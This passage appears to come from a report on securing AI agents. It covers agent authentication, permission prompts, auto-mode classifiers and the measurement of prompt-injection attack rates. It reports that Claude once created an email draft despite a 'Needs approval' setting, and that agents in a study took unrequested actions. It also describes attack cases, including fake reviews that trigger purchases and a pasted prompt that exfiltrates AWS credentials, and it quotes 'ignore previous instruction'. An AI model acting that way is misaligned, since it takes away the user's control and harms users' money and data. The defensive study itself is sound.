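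Consumer websites are likely to take longer, because they don't control the agents that visit them. NIST expects people to keep sharing passwords unless the secure option is also the easy one. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards, is in the early stages of work on agent credentials that would be linked to users' identities.

### What a signed request proves

A website can try to recognise an agent by its network address or by the name its software sends with each request. But any program can copy the name, and many unrelated customers of a cloud provider may share a range of addresses. The IETF's Web Bot Auth working group is developing a more reliable method based on digital signatures.

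*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes a way for agents to identify themselves to websites by signing their requests. The company that runs the agent publishes a public key at a web address it controls and keeps the matching private key secret. The agent's software signs each request to the grocery shop with the private key and includes the web address. The shop fetches the public key from that address and checks the signature. It can then recognise the company's agents on later visits and limit or block them.

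A valid signature proves only that someone with a key published at that address signed the request, not that the company is honest, the agent is harmless, or the user authorised the request. A dishonest company could abandon a blocked address and start again at a new one.

The signature has to cover the shop's hostname, but it can leave out the page, the action and the content. Anyone who copied such a signature could attach it to a different request to the same shop until it expired, which the draft recommends should take no more than 24 hours. The signature alone wouldn't give them access to the user's account, because it doesn't include the user's session cookie. An agent can prevent much of this reuse by also signing the action, the full web address and a digest of the content.

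Signing is voluntary. The IETF's *WG Action* (2025), which announced the working group, excludes methods for detecting automated visitors that don't sign their requests, so an unsigned agent in the user's live session can still look like the user. The group planned to submit its authentication standard for approval in April 2026, but in September it had only just adopted Meunier and Major's proposal as a working draft.

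Some agents may have good reasons not to identify themselves on every visit. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a system that would let a site admit wanted automated visitors and limit how often they return, without linking each request to a particular sender. This would protect privacy better than identifying the agent on each visit, but would be less useful for finding out which agent made a particular purchase.

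A signed request for the oil could still be one the user never wanted. The signature would show which company's agent sent it, and the cookie would show whose account it used, but neither would show what the user had asked for. Stronger logins don't solve this. Dominic Forrest of the identity company iProov points out that an agent may have authenticated with a valid passkey, a replacement for a password, although nobody has verified what the user specifically intended.

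To check the user's authorisation, the shop would need a separate record, approved by the user, of what this agent may do. A token for one order of up to $80 would stop the agent from spending $500, but it would still allow an order with $60 of ingredients and $15 of oil. The shop could tell that the oil was unauthorised only if the user had also approved a list of items.

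## Deciding when to ask the user

A shop that receives an order for truffle oil can't tell whether the customer wanted it, but the agent can ask the customer before placing the order. Asking can catch mistakes that no general rule covers, because only the user knows what they meant to buy. But the user may not read the question or understand what will happen if they agree. Asking also gives little protection if an attacker has already persuaded the user to agree.

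### How often people say yes

Users of Claude Code approved about 93% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic. Claude Code's sandbox cut the number of requests by 84%, but users were still approving 97% of those they saw by August 2026, when Anthropic published *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. An experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers is better evidence. Partway through a coding session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the request came early in the session, but about 5% did after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer protecting real code, but that doesn't explain why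 they became less careful as the session went on.

People seem to review plans more carefully than individual permission requests. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of permission requests. Many of the plan rejections probably concern quality more than safety, but an agent that shows the user its whole shopping list once may still get a more careful answer than one that asks about each item.

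### Letting a model approve actions

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code for individual and team subscribers. A classifier, a model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked, now handles most of the approval prompts that users used to answer.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that reading files and editing the project don't need a classifier's approval. For most other actions, the classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or tool outputs, so neither of those can directly influence its decision. A quick first check blocks anything doubtful, and a slower second check reviews what the first one blocked.

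In Anthropic's tests, the classifier missed 17% of overeager actions, in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. It blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 actions, of which 10 are overeager:

| | Allowed | Blocked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overeager actions | 1.7 | 8.3 | 10 |
| Harmless actions | 986 | 4 | 990 |

About a third of the blocks are mistakes, but they do little harm because Claude can usually find another way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude goes back to asking the user. The roughly two overeager actions that get through are more serious, since either could delete something important. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

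In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who asks Claude to clean up a proposed code change, for instance, hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

Auto mode still did far better than the testers, blocking 89% of the dangerous commands they saw. It is a good replacement for clicking "Allow" by reflex, but it may be worse than reading every command. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

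These figures come from coding, but in October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps. A classifier that can't see tool output can still read a deletion command in full, whereas it can infer very little from a click's pixel coordinates. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, and the tests included browser tasks. None of the attacks succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded without it, so the test can't show how much the classifier helped.

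### What a confirmation has to state

A developer who sees `rm -rf` in a permission request knows that it deletes a folder and everything in it. Anthropic doesn't expect an office worker to judge `find . -name "*.tmp" -exec rm {} \;`, which deletes every file ending in `.tmp` in the current folder and its subfolders. But the command at least specifies its effect, and the user could ask a colleague to explain it.

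The effect of a click depends on the website. In *Agent Data Injection*, Choi describes planting a fake review on a shopping page. When a user asked Claude for Chrome to summarise the reviews, the agent clicked a button that immediately ordered a product. If the agent had first asked "May I click this button to continue?", even an expert might have approved the click.

A useful confirmation therefore describes the result of the click. For the recipe, it might read:

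> Place a $75 order at Green Basket from the account ana@example.com? The order includes truffle oil ($15), which is not in the recipe. Green Basket will receive your home address and charge the card ending 4417. You can cancel until 6 p.m. today.

Before the agent places an order, the software should ask the user to confirm it, showing the account, the recipient, the amount, the data being sent and whether the user can undo the order. The software should take these details from the order itself, because an agent misled by a customer review may describe the order wrongly.

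An approval should also cover only what the user saw. *Janus* (2026), a system for checking and recording agents' actions, ties each approval to the exact proposal under review. If the total rises to $90 after the user agrees, the software should ask again.

OpenAI follows similar principles for site tools, which are functions that a website offers directly to an agent. According to OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*, ChatGPT explains what sensitive information it will share, where it will send it, and why. It asks for approval immediately before sending, even if the user has already approved the website or the task. Instructions from the website don't count as the user's approval.

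But a clearly worded request doesn't guarantee a good decision. Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the assigned tasks, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The agent's permission requests named the data, recipient or amount in plain language.

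People who decided on every action separately still allowed 40% of the unrequested ones. One of these was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% allowed and many users might welcome. Excluding that call, they allowed 32%. The participants also had nothing real to lose, so people may be more careful with their own money.

Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money and deleting things. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them. They then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Yan recruited part of this group separately, so the comparison with the first group is imperfect. But this group saw fewer requests and approved more of them, so fatigue can't be the only problem.

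### When Chrome asks

Chrome's agent asks only at certain points. Parker lists them:

- before it opens a site on a list of sensitive sites, such as banks and medical portals
- before Chrome's password manager signs in to a site
- before purchases, payments, messages and other consequential actions

In the recipe task, the agent would probably open the grocery shop without asking, because the shop is unlikely to be on the list. It would ask before signing in. It could then add flour, and perhaps truffle oil, to the cart without asking again. At the payment page, it should either ask for permission or have the user complete the purchase. The user could remove the oil then.

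The list of sensitive sites is a fixed check, so a persuasive web page can't stop the agent from asking. Recognising a consequential action is harder, and Parker writes only that the agent "will try to pause" before one. For example, a one-click order button may not lead to a payment page, and the agent may not treat a changed delivery address as consequential.

*What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) describes a browser agent that avoids some of this judgement by asking the user before it acts on any part of a page supplied by a third party, such as an advert. That would help with a fake button in an advert, but not with the shop's own order button. In the benchmark, 959 of 1,091 simulated attacks targeted parts of the page that belonged to the site itself, so asking about third-party content can't be the only defence.

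In Chrome, the user can also follow the agent's work log, pause the task or take it over. Taking over at the payment page gives the user strong oversight, because they see the actual basket and make the final click. But the payment page won't show that the agent pasted the user's address into the recipe site's comment form ten minutes earlier, so the user would have to read the log to find out.

Experienced users of Claude Code tend to supervise this way. They let it act without approval about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt it more often. Interrupting works only if the user notices the problem in time, and an agent may need just one click to place an order or send a message.

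### When OpenAI's browsers ask

On financial sites, the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser paused to make sure the user was watching, according to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas*. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* set August 9, 2026 as the date Atlas would stop working.

ChatGPT's current cloud browser runs on a remote computer and can continue after the user has closed their own computer, so OpenAI can't assume anyone is watching. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* explains that the agent asks before it visits each new website. The user can instead let ChatGPT review addresses and ask only about those that seem unsafe. The user can also allow every site, but OpenAI advises against this.

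Permission to visit a site doesn't include permission to spend money there. The agent is supposed to ask separately before doing anything that is hard to reverse or creates a commitment, such as a booking or payment. When a site requires a login, another model first checks the sign-in request for signs of phishing.

The user can take over this browser through a link, but the takeover may not always work. In MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*, the reviewer received requests to take over but sometimes found the interface frozen. Builders who rely on takeover should test it on the devices users will have with them.

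The ChatGPT desktop app has a built-in browser with its own logins, and an extension can connect the agent to the user's Chrome. Both ask before using a new website. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* tells users to check which account is active before letting the agent continue. OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* describes an option to stop asking about websites, which OpenAI labels an elevated risk. There is no such option for browsing history, so the agent must ask every time it accesses it.

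Chrome asks the user only about sensitive sites and actions. For a search across many unfamiliar shops, this seems better than OpenAI's default, provided Chrome's other checks keep the agent away from irrelevant sites. OpenAI's rule about explaining what data will be sent where is clearer than anything Parker describes.

A setting's name doesn't always reveal when an agent will ask. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Claude's chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though it was set to "Needs approval". Claude explained that it had inferred permission from the user's prompt. Michael and Roesner also found no way to set permissions for the remote browser that ChatGPT's agent mode used before the current cloud browser.

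### When the user delivers the attack

Approval assumes that the user is on guard against the attacker. In Anthropic's phishing exercise of February 2026, the attacker approached the user first.

An employee received an email that looked like ordinary collaboration. It asked something like "can you run this for me?" and included a prompt ready to paste. One of the prompt's setup steps told Claude to read `~/.aws/credentials`, which holds keys to a company's Amazon cloud account, then encode the contents and send them out. The employee ran the prompt, and Claude sent out the credentials in 24 of 25 runs.

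Anthropic believes a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same thing. An approval request might not have helped, since the employee had already agreed to run the prompt. Blocking access to the credentials file or to the outside address would have worked regardless of who had asked.

The attack could have spread by accident, because the researchers posted the working prompt in the company's Slack, a workplace chat service that some internal agents read. After someone pointed this out, the team added a distinctive string of text to the thread so they could tell if an agent picked up the prompt.

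Anthropic has since added "hard denies" to auto mode. These are categories of action, such as sending secrets outside, that the classifier is designed never to approve, even at the user's request. The user can still leave auto mode or run the command by hand, so a sufficiently persuasive attacker could ask the user to do that instead.

People can pass attacks to browser agents in the same way. A user might copy a "money-saving prompt" from a forum and paste it into an agent that is signed in to the grocery shop. The prompt could include a step to change the delivery address, and the agent would receive that step as the user's own instruction. Evidence is scarce on how often people do this with web agents, but PromptArmor's attack on Cowork also began with a user uploading a helpful-looking file from the internet.

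### When a limit should replace the question

An agent can ask fewer questions by predicting the user's answers. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people to imagine training a personal assistant and to decide what data it could share. When participants mistakenly believed that a task needed certain data, they shared it 78.2% of the time. They were more cautious with sensitive data, sometimes too cautious, and withheld their Social Security number in about 46% of cases.

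Wu and colleagues then built a model that predicts a person's choices from their earlier decisions and those of similar people. It predicted 85.1% of "always share" and "never share" decisions correctly, compared with about 69% for approving everything. Accuracy rose to 94.4% when the model made predictions only for the 25.9% of requests where its confidence was highest. Accuracy for payment details was 59.1%.

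Such a model could handle routine requests, like sharing the user's film preferences, and leave payment details to the user. But it learns what people would choose, which may differ from what the task needs. If a user habitually shares too much, a model that accurately predicts their choices will also share too much.

A fixed limit is better than asking the user when the answer should always be the same, or when one careless "yes" could cause lasting harm. The invoice agent never needs to order anything, so its builder can block orders without involving the user. Anthropic's *Claude for Chrome permissions guide* bars purchases and financial transactions whatever the user has permitted. It always requires explicit permission before the agent grants an authorisation, such as by pressing "Approve access", as Hossen's agent did. These rules can work only if the software recognises what a click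 will do, which Choi's one-click order suggests can be hard.

The grocery agent needs to spend money, so it should have a spending limit and also ask the user about the final order. *Janus* tested a similar limit on loans. In two tests, a fixed check refused all 41 loans that the model declared to be over the limit, while a reviewer that approved everything let them through. But the check also allowed payment of seven loans whose amounts the model had understated. The software should therefore apply the grocery limit to the total the shop will charge, regardless of what the agent reports.

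## Testing both kinds of agent

The builder of the invoice agent may have a container, a proxy, a separate browser profile and a block on orders. To find out whether these defenses stop the planted line, somebody has to attack the finished agent many times and count how often the attacks succeed. The resulting attack success rate depends heavily on how the tester set up the test. Anthropic's published rates for attacks on Claude Opus 5 in coding tasks range from under 1% of attempts to over 90%.

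### Setting up the test

A tester should settle four things before the first attack, because it's tempting to choose flattering definitions afterwards. For the invoice agent, they might be:

1. The attacker's goal is to get the latest message in the user's mailbox to an outside address.
2. The attacker gets 50 attempts in each scenario and may reword the planted line after each failure.
3. The agent runs with the safeguards a customer would have, and the tester records the exact model and settings.
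4. Harm occurs when the message arrives in a test inbox that the tester controls.

A test's result can change several-fold depending on how it defines harm. In the *AgentHijack* tests, most of the malicious commands the models wrote did no damage. Scoring software should therefore check the actual outcome, such as the state of the inbox, regardless of what the model wrote about its intentions.

A test also can't measure an agent's resistance to an attack the agent never encounters, for example because it never opens the poisoned invoice. Anthropic chooses browser scenarios in which the model always sees the attack. In an earlier test, it calculated the rate using only the attacks each model encountered.

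The tester should then pursue the same goal in a coding task, on a desktop and in a browser, and report a separate rate for each. Each scenario also needs a harmless version without the planted line, to show whether the agent can do the job at all and whether the safeguards block legitimate invoices.

Recording the settings correctly matters. Gray Swan, a security firm that runs many of Anthropic's tests, found that some runs labelled "without thinking", meaning that the model acted without first reasoning at length, actually had reasoning turned on. In screen tasks, Opus 5's rate without reasoning was 0.39% of attempts before the correction and 3.57% after it, although the later test also differed in other ways.

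### Opus 4.6 and the apparent safety of coding

Developers publish many of these results in system cards, documents that describe how they tested a model. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026. According to VentureBeat, every attack on that model in a constrained coding environment failed, even without safeguards. In graphical tasks with reasoning on and no safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

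These results can't come from attempts that all have the same independent chance of success. If they did, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − 0.178)ⁿ, which passes 79% after eight attempts and is almost exactly 100% after 200.

The measured 78.6% shows that attacks succeeded easily in some scenarios but failed in all 200 attempts in others. Anthropic's later screen tests used 14 scenarios, and the percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14, so attacks probably never succeeded in three scenarios, even without safeguards. A builder who gets a result like this should check which scenarios the attacks succeeded in and what those scenarios have in common, since the average doesn't show this.

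An older model shows the same pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports attack success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, the rate would have been 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100.

Later tests don't support the conclusion that agents are safe when they work with text and vulnerable when they look at screens, though the February figures seem to suggest it.

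### Fable 5.1 on four tests

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on September 1, starts with a result that resembles February's. It comes from a benchmark that Gray Swan built with AI companies, the UK government's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart. In public competitions, people wrote injections meant to make agents leak private data, destroy files, compromise a system or move money. Gray Swan removed duplicates and kept 1,804 attacks that worked well across different models, covering 37 scenarios.

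Given 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded against Fable 5.1 in graphical tasks 4.1% of the time, compared with 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tool use, where the agent calls ready-made functions. The overall rate was 1.0%, and reporting it alone would have hidden the weakness in graphical tasks.

The same card reports tests with browser attacks by professional testers and with Shade, Gray Swan's attacking software, which learns from its failures. The table shows how many scenarios had at least one successful attack, with the share of successful attempts in brackets. The safeguards in the first three rows are detection probes, which inspect what a tool returns and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction. The browser row uses auto mode, which adds the classifier that checks the agent's actions.

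| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attempts per scenario | Without these safeguards | With them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, first Shade attacker | 200 | 31 of 40 (9.26%) | 18 of 40 (2.05%) |
| Coding, stronger Shade attacker | 200 | 38 of 40 (56.87%) | 36 of 40 (12.80%) |
| Graphical screen, Shade | 200 | 2 of 14 (0.07%) | 2 of 14 (0.07%) |
| Browser, professional testers' attacks | 10 | 10 of 110 (2.64%) | 0 of 110 (0%) |

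Here coding agents did far worse than computer-use agents, so coding isn't inherently safe. A code-execution agent reads READMEs, error messages and other people's files, and an attacker can keep trying different wording in them to find an attack that works, just as on a web page. The zero for Opus 4.6 applied to one model in one constrained environment, and both the model and the attacker changed.

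The table doesn't prove the opposite rule either. The scenarios and attackers differ from row to row, and the browser attackers had 10 attempts per scenario instead of 200. There were also only 14 screen scenarios. Attackers broke two of them, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 43% for the true share.

### When an older model answers

Much of the coding result reflects an older model's answers rather than Fable 5.1's. The product uses classifiers to detect dangerous cybersecurity or biology requests and passes those to the older model to answer. In the first coding test, the older model, Opus 4.8, answered 95% of the requests. Attacks succeeded in 9.77% of those and in none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered.

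In Opus 5's own system card, the first Shade attacker broke 13 of the 40 coding scenarios. In the September card, whose test included the switch to an older model, the same attacker broke 27. Sonnet 5 never handed over a request in this test, and the attacker broke seven of its scenarios both times. A safeguard against people using the model for hacking had therefore made the product easier to hijack. Anthropic is working on how its classifiers interact.

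Switching had a similar effect in the browser test. About 16% of attempts involved an older model, and these produced 21 of the 29 successful attacks. Roughly 12% of them succeeded, compared with just under 1% of the attempts that used only Fable 5.1.

Fable 5.1 may not be almost immune on its own, because the classifiers controlled which requests it answered and may have removed the most dangerous ones. Builders should test the whole product, including the older models, because that is what users get.

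Switching made no visible difference on Gray Swan's benchmark. There was one success in the 1,653 runs where the older models answered, and there were four in the 5,471 runs where Fable 5.1 answered.

A rate measured on this release may not hold for the next one. Fable 5.2, from November, still routes cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, but Help Net Security reports that Anthropic counted about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks in early use. If fewer injected requests now reach Opus 4.8, the coding results could change considerably, even with no change in how well Fable itself resists attacks.

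### What small numbers can show

Together, those runs had five successes in 7,124 attempts, or 0.07%. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the chance of at least one success in 15 would be 1 − (1 − 5/7,124)¹⁵, or about 1.05%, close to the 1.0% that Gray Swan measured.

The match doesn't show that the scenarios were equally hard. When successes are this rare, 15 attempts are nearly 15 times as likely as one attempt to produce a success, for almost any distribution of successes across scenarios. Even if all five successes had come from a single scenario out of 37 equally tested ones, the average chance of at least one success in 15 attempts would still be about 0.9%. With only five successes, the true rate for one attempt is also uncertain and could plausibly be as low as 0.02% or as high as 0.16%.

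A count of zero needs even more careful interpretation, because the true rate may be higher. With auto mode on, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in any of 129 browser scenarios, which led to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If attacks really worked in 2.3% of scenarios like these, the chance of seeing none in 129 would be 0.977¹²⁹, or about 5%. The test therefore can't rule out a rate of up to about 2.3% at the 95% level. Dividing three by the number of scenarios gives approximately the same limit. For Fable 5.1, which had no successful attacks in 110 scenarios, the limit is about 2.7%.

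The ten attempts at each scenario used the same page, so they aren't independent evidence. If auto mode recognises an attack once, it will probably recognise it again. It would therefore be wrong to divide three by the total of 1,290 attempts and report a limit of 0.23%.

The 2.3% limit also assumes that the 129 scenarios are a fair sample of the attacks the agent will face. Nobody can draw such a sample, since it would have to include attacks not yet invented. If attackers find a method the testers didn't think of, the true rate could be much higher, and more runs on the same pages wouldn't reveal it.

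The comparison with and without safeguards is more reliable. Attacks on the older Opus 4.8 succeeded in 81 of the 129 scenarios without safeguards and in one with auto mode. Attacks on Claude Mythos 5 succeeded in 71 scenarios without safeguards and in none with auto mode. These differences are too large to be luck, so auto mode clearly stopped almost all of these attacks, although the test doesn't show how much its probes and its classifier each contributed.

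Which rate matters depends on what the attacker can do. Against the stronger Shade attacker, probes cut successful attempts on Fable 5.1 from 56.87% to 12.80%, but the number of broken scenarios fell only from 38 to 36. If an outsider sends the same poisoned invoice to 1,000 companies with agents like this one, the share of successful attempts is the better guide, and at these rates the probes would reduce the number of victims from about 570 to about 130. The number of broken scenarios is more relevant for a supplier who can send one company a reworded invoice every week, and in that case the probes help little.

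### Transferred and adaptive attacks

The stronger Shade attacker also explains the wide range in attack success rates against Opus 5. In the same system card and the same 40 coding scenarios, with Opus 5's reasoning on, 2.68% of the first attacker's attempts succeeded, compared with 90.93% of the stronger attacker's. Gray Swan had trained the stronger attacker for longer and on a wider variety of attacks.

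In a transferred attack, the attacker runs an attack developed against one model unchanged against another, whereas in an adaptive attack, the attacker revises it in response to the target's behaviour. Gray Swan's benchmark consists of transferred attacks. Models that took part in the competitions tend to do worse on it because people wrote many of the attacks with those models in mind. Anthropic therefore leaves these models out of its comparison, but their poor results suggest how much tailoring an attack to a model can help the attacker.

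Shade is an adaptive tool, but for the first coding test Gray Swan trained it on the 40 scenarios using earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged on newer models. Its attacks could therefore be tuned to the tasks but not to the newest model's mistakes. In the screen test, the attacker optimised its attacks directly on the 14 test cases.

Anthropic regards these conditions as deliberately generous to the attacker. A real outsider usually doesn't know the user's exact task, and repeated failures may attract attention. That is a reasonable argument against reading 56.87% as a forecast, but it's weaker for common products and routine tasks. An outsider could install the same agent, give it a routine task such as totalling invoices, and practise in private before sending the attack to anyone.

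The browser attacks were also transferred. Professional testers developed the current set against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then applied it to newer models. Fable 5.1's zero in 110 with auto mode therefore shows that a good collection of existing attacks failed, but it is much weaker evidence of how well auto mode would resist an attacker who can practise against it. *SnapGuard*, for instance, lost most of its benefit once the attacker could revise the pop-ups.

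An earlier browser test by Anthropic was closer to an adaptive one, because the attacker had 100 attempts in each environment and could adapt. Against Opus 4.5, 8.0% of the attacks that the model encountered succeeded with no safeguards, 7.6% with the old safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. The old safeguards barely helped, and a tester who measured only the product with all safeguards on would have missed this.

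Both methods are worth using for the invoice agent. A fixed set of transferred attacks takes little effort to run after every update and shows whether something has got worse. Before the agent gets access to a real mailbox, somebody should also spend a few days attacking that exact product and revising each attempt. If they find a way in, the builder should add it to the fixed set.

### Figures from other developers

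The same comparison is hard to make for other companies' agents. In spring 2026, VentureBeat compared what four developers had published about prompt injection. Anthropic had published results for tool use, coding, computer use and browsers. OpenAI had published a single score for GPT-5.5, covering known attacks through connectors, which link a model to services such as email. Meta's results came from AgentDojo's 97 tasks, and Google had published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models.

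Gray Swan's benchmark partly fills the gap. The version that Anthropic reported for Opus 5 has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Muse Spark, and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Two other GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, had rates of 30.4% and 43.9%. In the larger September version, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate among models from developers other than Anthropic, at 9.2%, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

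Claude's lead is too large to dismiss, but the exact ratios are less reliable. Gray Swan tested other developers' models through their public services, which may include extra safeguards. Opus 5's rate also rose from 2.0% to 4.8% between the benchmark's two versions, which used different scenarios and attacks and handled the switch to older models differently. Models are therefore best compared using figures from the same version.

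Later releases seem to have kept improving. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test. But the same summary warns that it is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in at least some circumstances.

### How the harness changes the result

A system card usually tests a model inside its developer's own software, but many builders connect the model to a different harness. *Harness Matters* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) measured how much difference the harness makes. The study combined six open-source web-agent harnesses with seven models and ran 505 attack tasks. Some attacks came from a malicious user, some from instructions planted in a page, and the rest from deceptive page design.

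The researchers paired each attack with a harmless version of the same interaction. They counted a successful defence when the agent completed the harmless version but didn't carry out the attack. They excluded cases where it failed at both, because failing to download a malicious file isn't resistance if the agent can't find the download button.

This correction matters most for weak agents. One harness, Agent-E, had an attack success rate of 20.24% on the 61.33% of its cases that counted. If Wu and colleagues had divided by all the tasks, the rate would have been about 12%.

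With GPT-4o as the model for both harnesses, Agent-E resisted 83.79% of attacks and Skyvern 2.0 resisted 42.89%. The harness can therefore matter as much as the choice of model. Skyvern 2.0 was also the most capable of the six, with 85.25% of its cases counting, so a harness that is good at completing tasks may be just as good at completing the attacker's.

The best harness also depends on the model. In Agent-E, GPT-4o resisted more attacks than the newer Claude Opus 4.5, which resisted 75.19%. In Skyvern 1.0, Opus 4.5 resisted 91.55% and GPT-4o only 61.94%. In a statistical model that accounted for task difficulty, the harness, the model and the combination of the two all affected the outcome. A builder therefore can't assume that a model and a harness that did well in separate tests will also do well together.

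Some of the unsafe actions needed no malicious text. In one task, the user wanted to select a course, and the page contained a credit card field that an agent might fill in simply because it was there. For SeeAct, another of the harnesses, such "naive" attacks succeeded 50.00% of the time in the prompt injection tasks, compared with 49.37% for attacks with explicit instructions. Wu and colleagues found that phrases such as "ignore previous instruction" sometimes alerted the model, whereas an ordinary-looking field didn't. Tests of the invoice agent should therefore include a portal page that asks for unnecessary bank details but contains no suspicious instructions.

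Attacks succeeded less often against two commercial systems than against the open-source harnesses as a group, where the success rate was 32.55%. The rate was 15.14% for Gemini Computer Use, running Gemini 3.7 Flash, and 16.85% for Claude Computer Use, running the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Both were weakest against deceptive design, where attacks succeeded 25.51% and 22.12% of the time, respectively. The attacks came from earlier datasets and didn't adapt to either product, so a determined attacker would probably succeed more often.

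Wu and colleagues also changed individual parts of the harnesses to see which ones helped. Filtering what the model sees of a web page and having the planner check each step against the user's original goal appeared to help against attacks from web pages. Interpreting the request in more detail and reasoning about risk before acting helped against malicious users.
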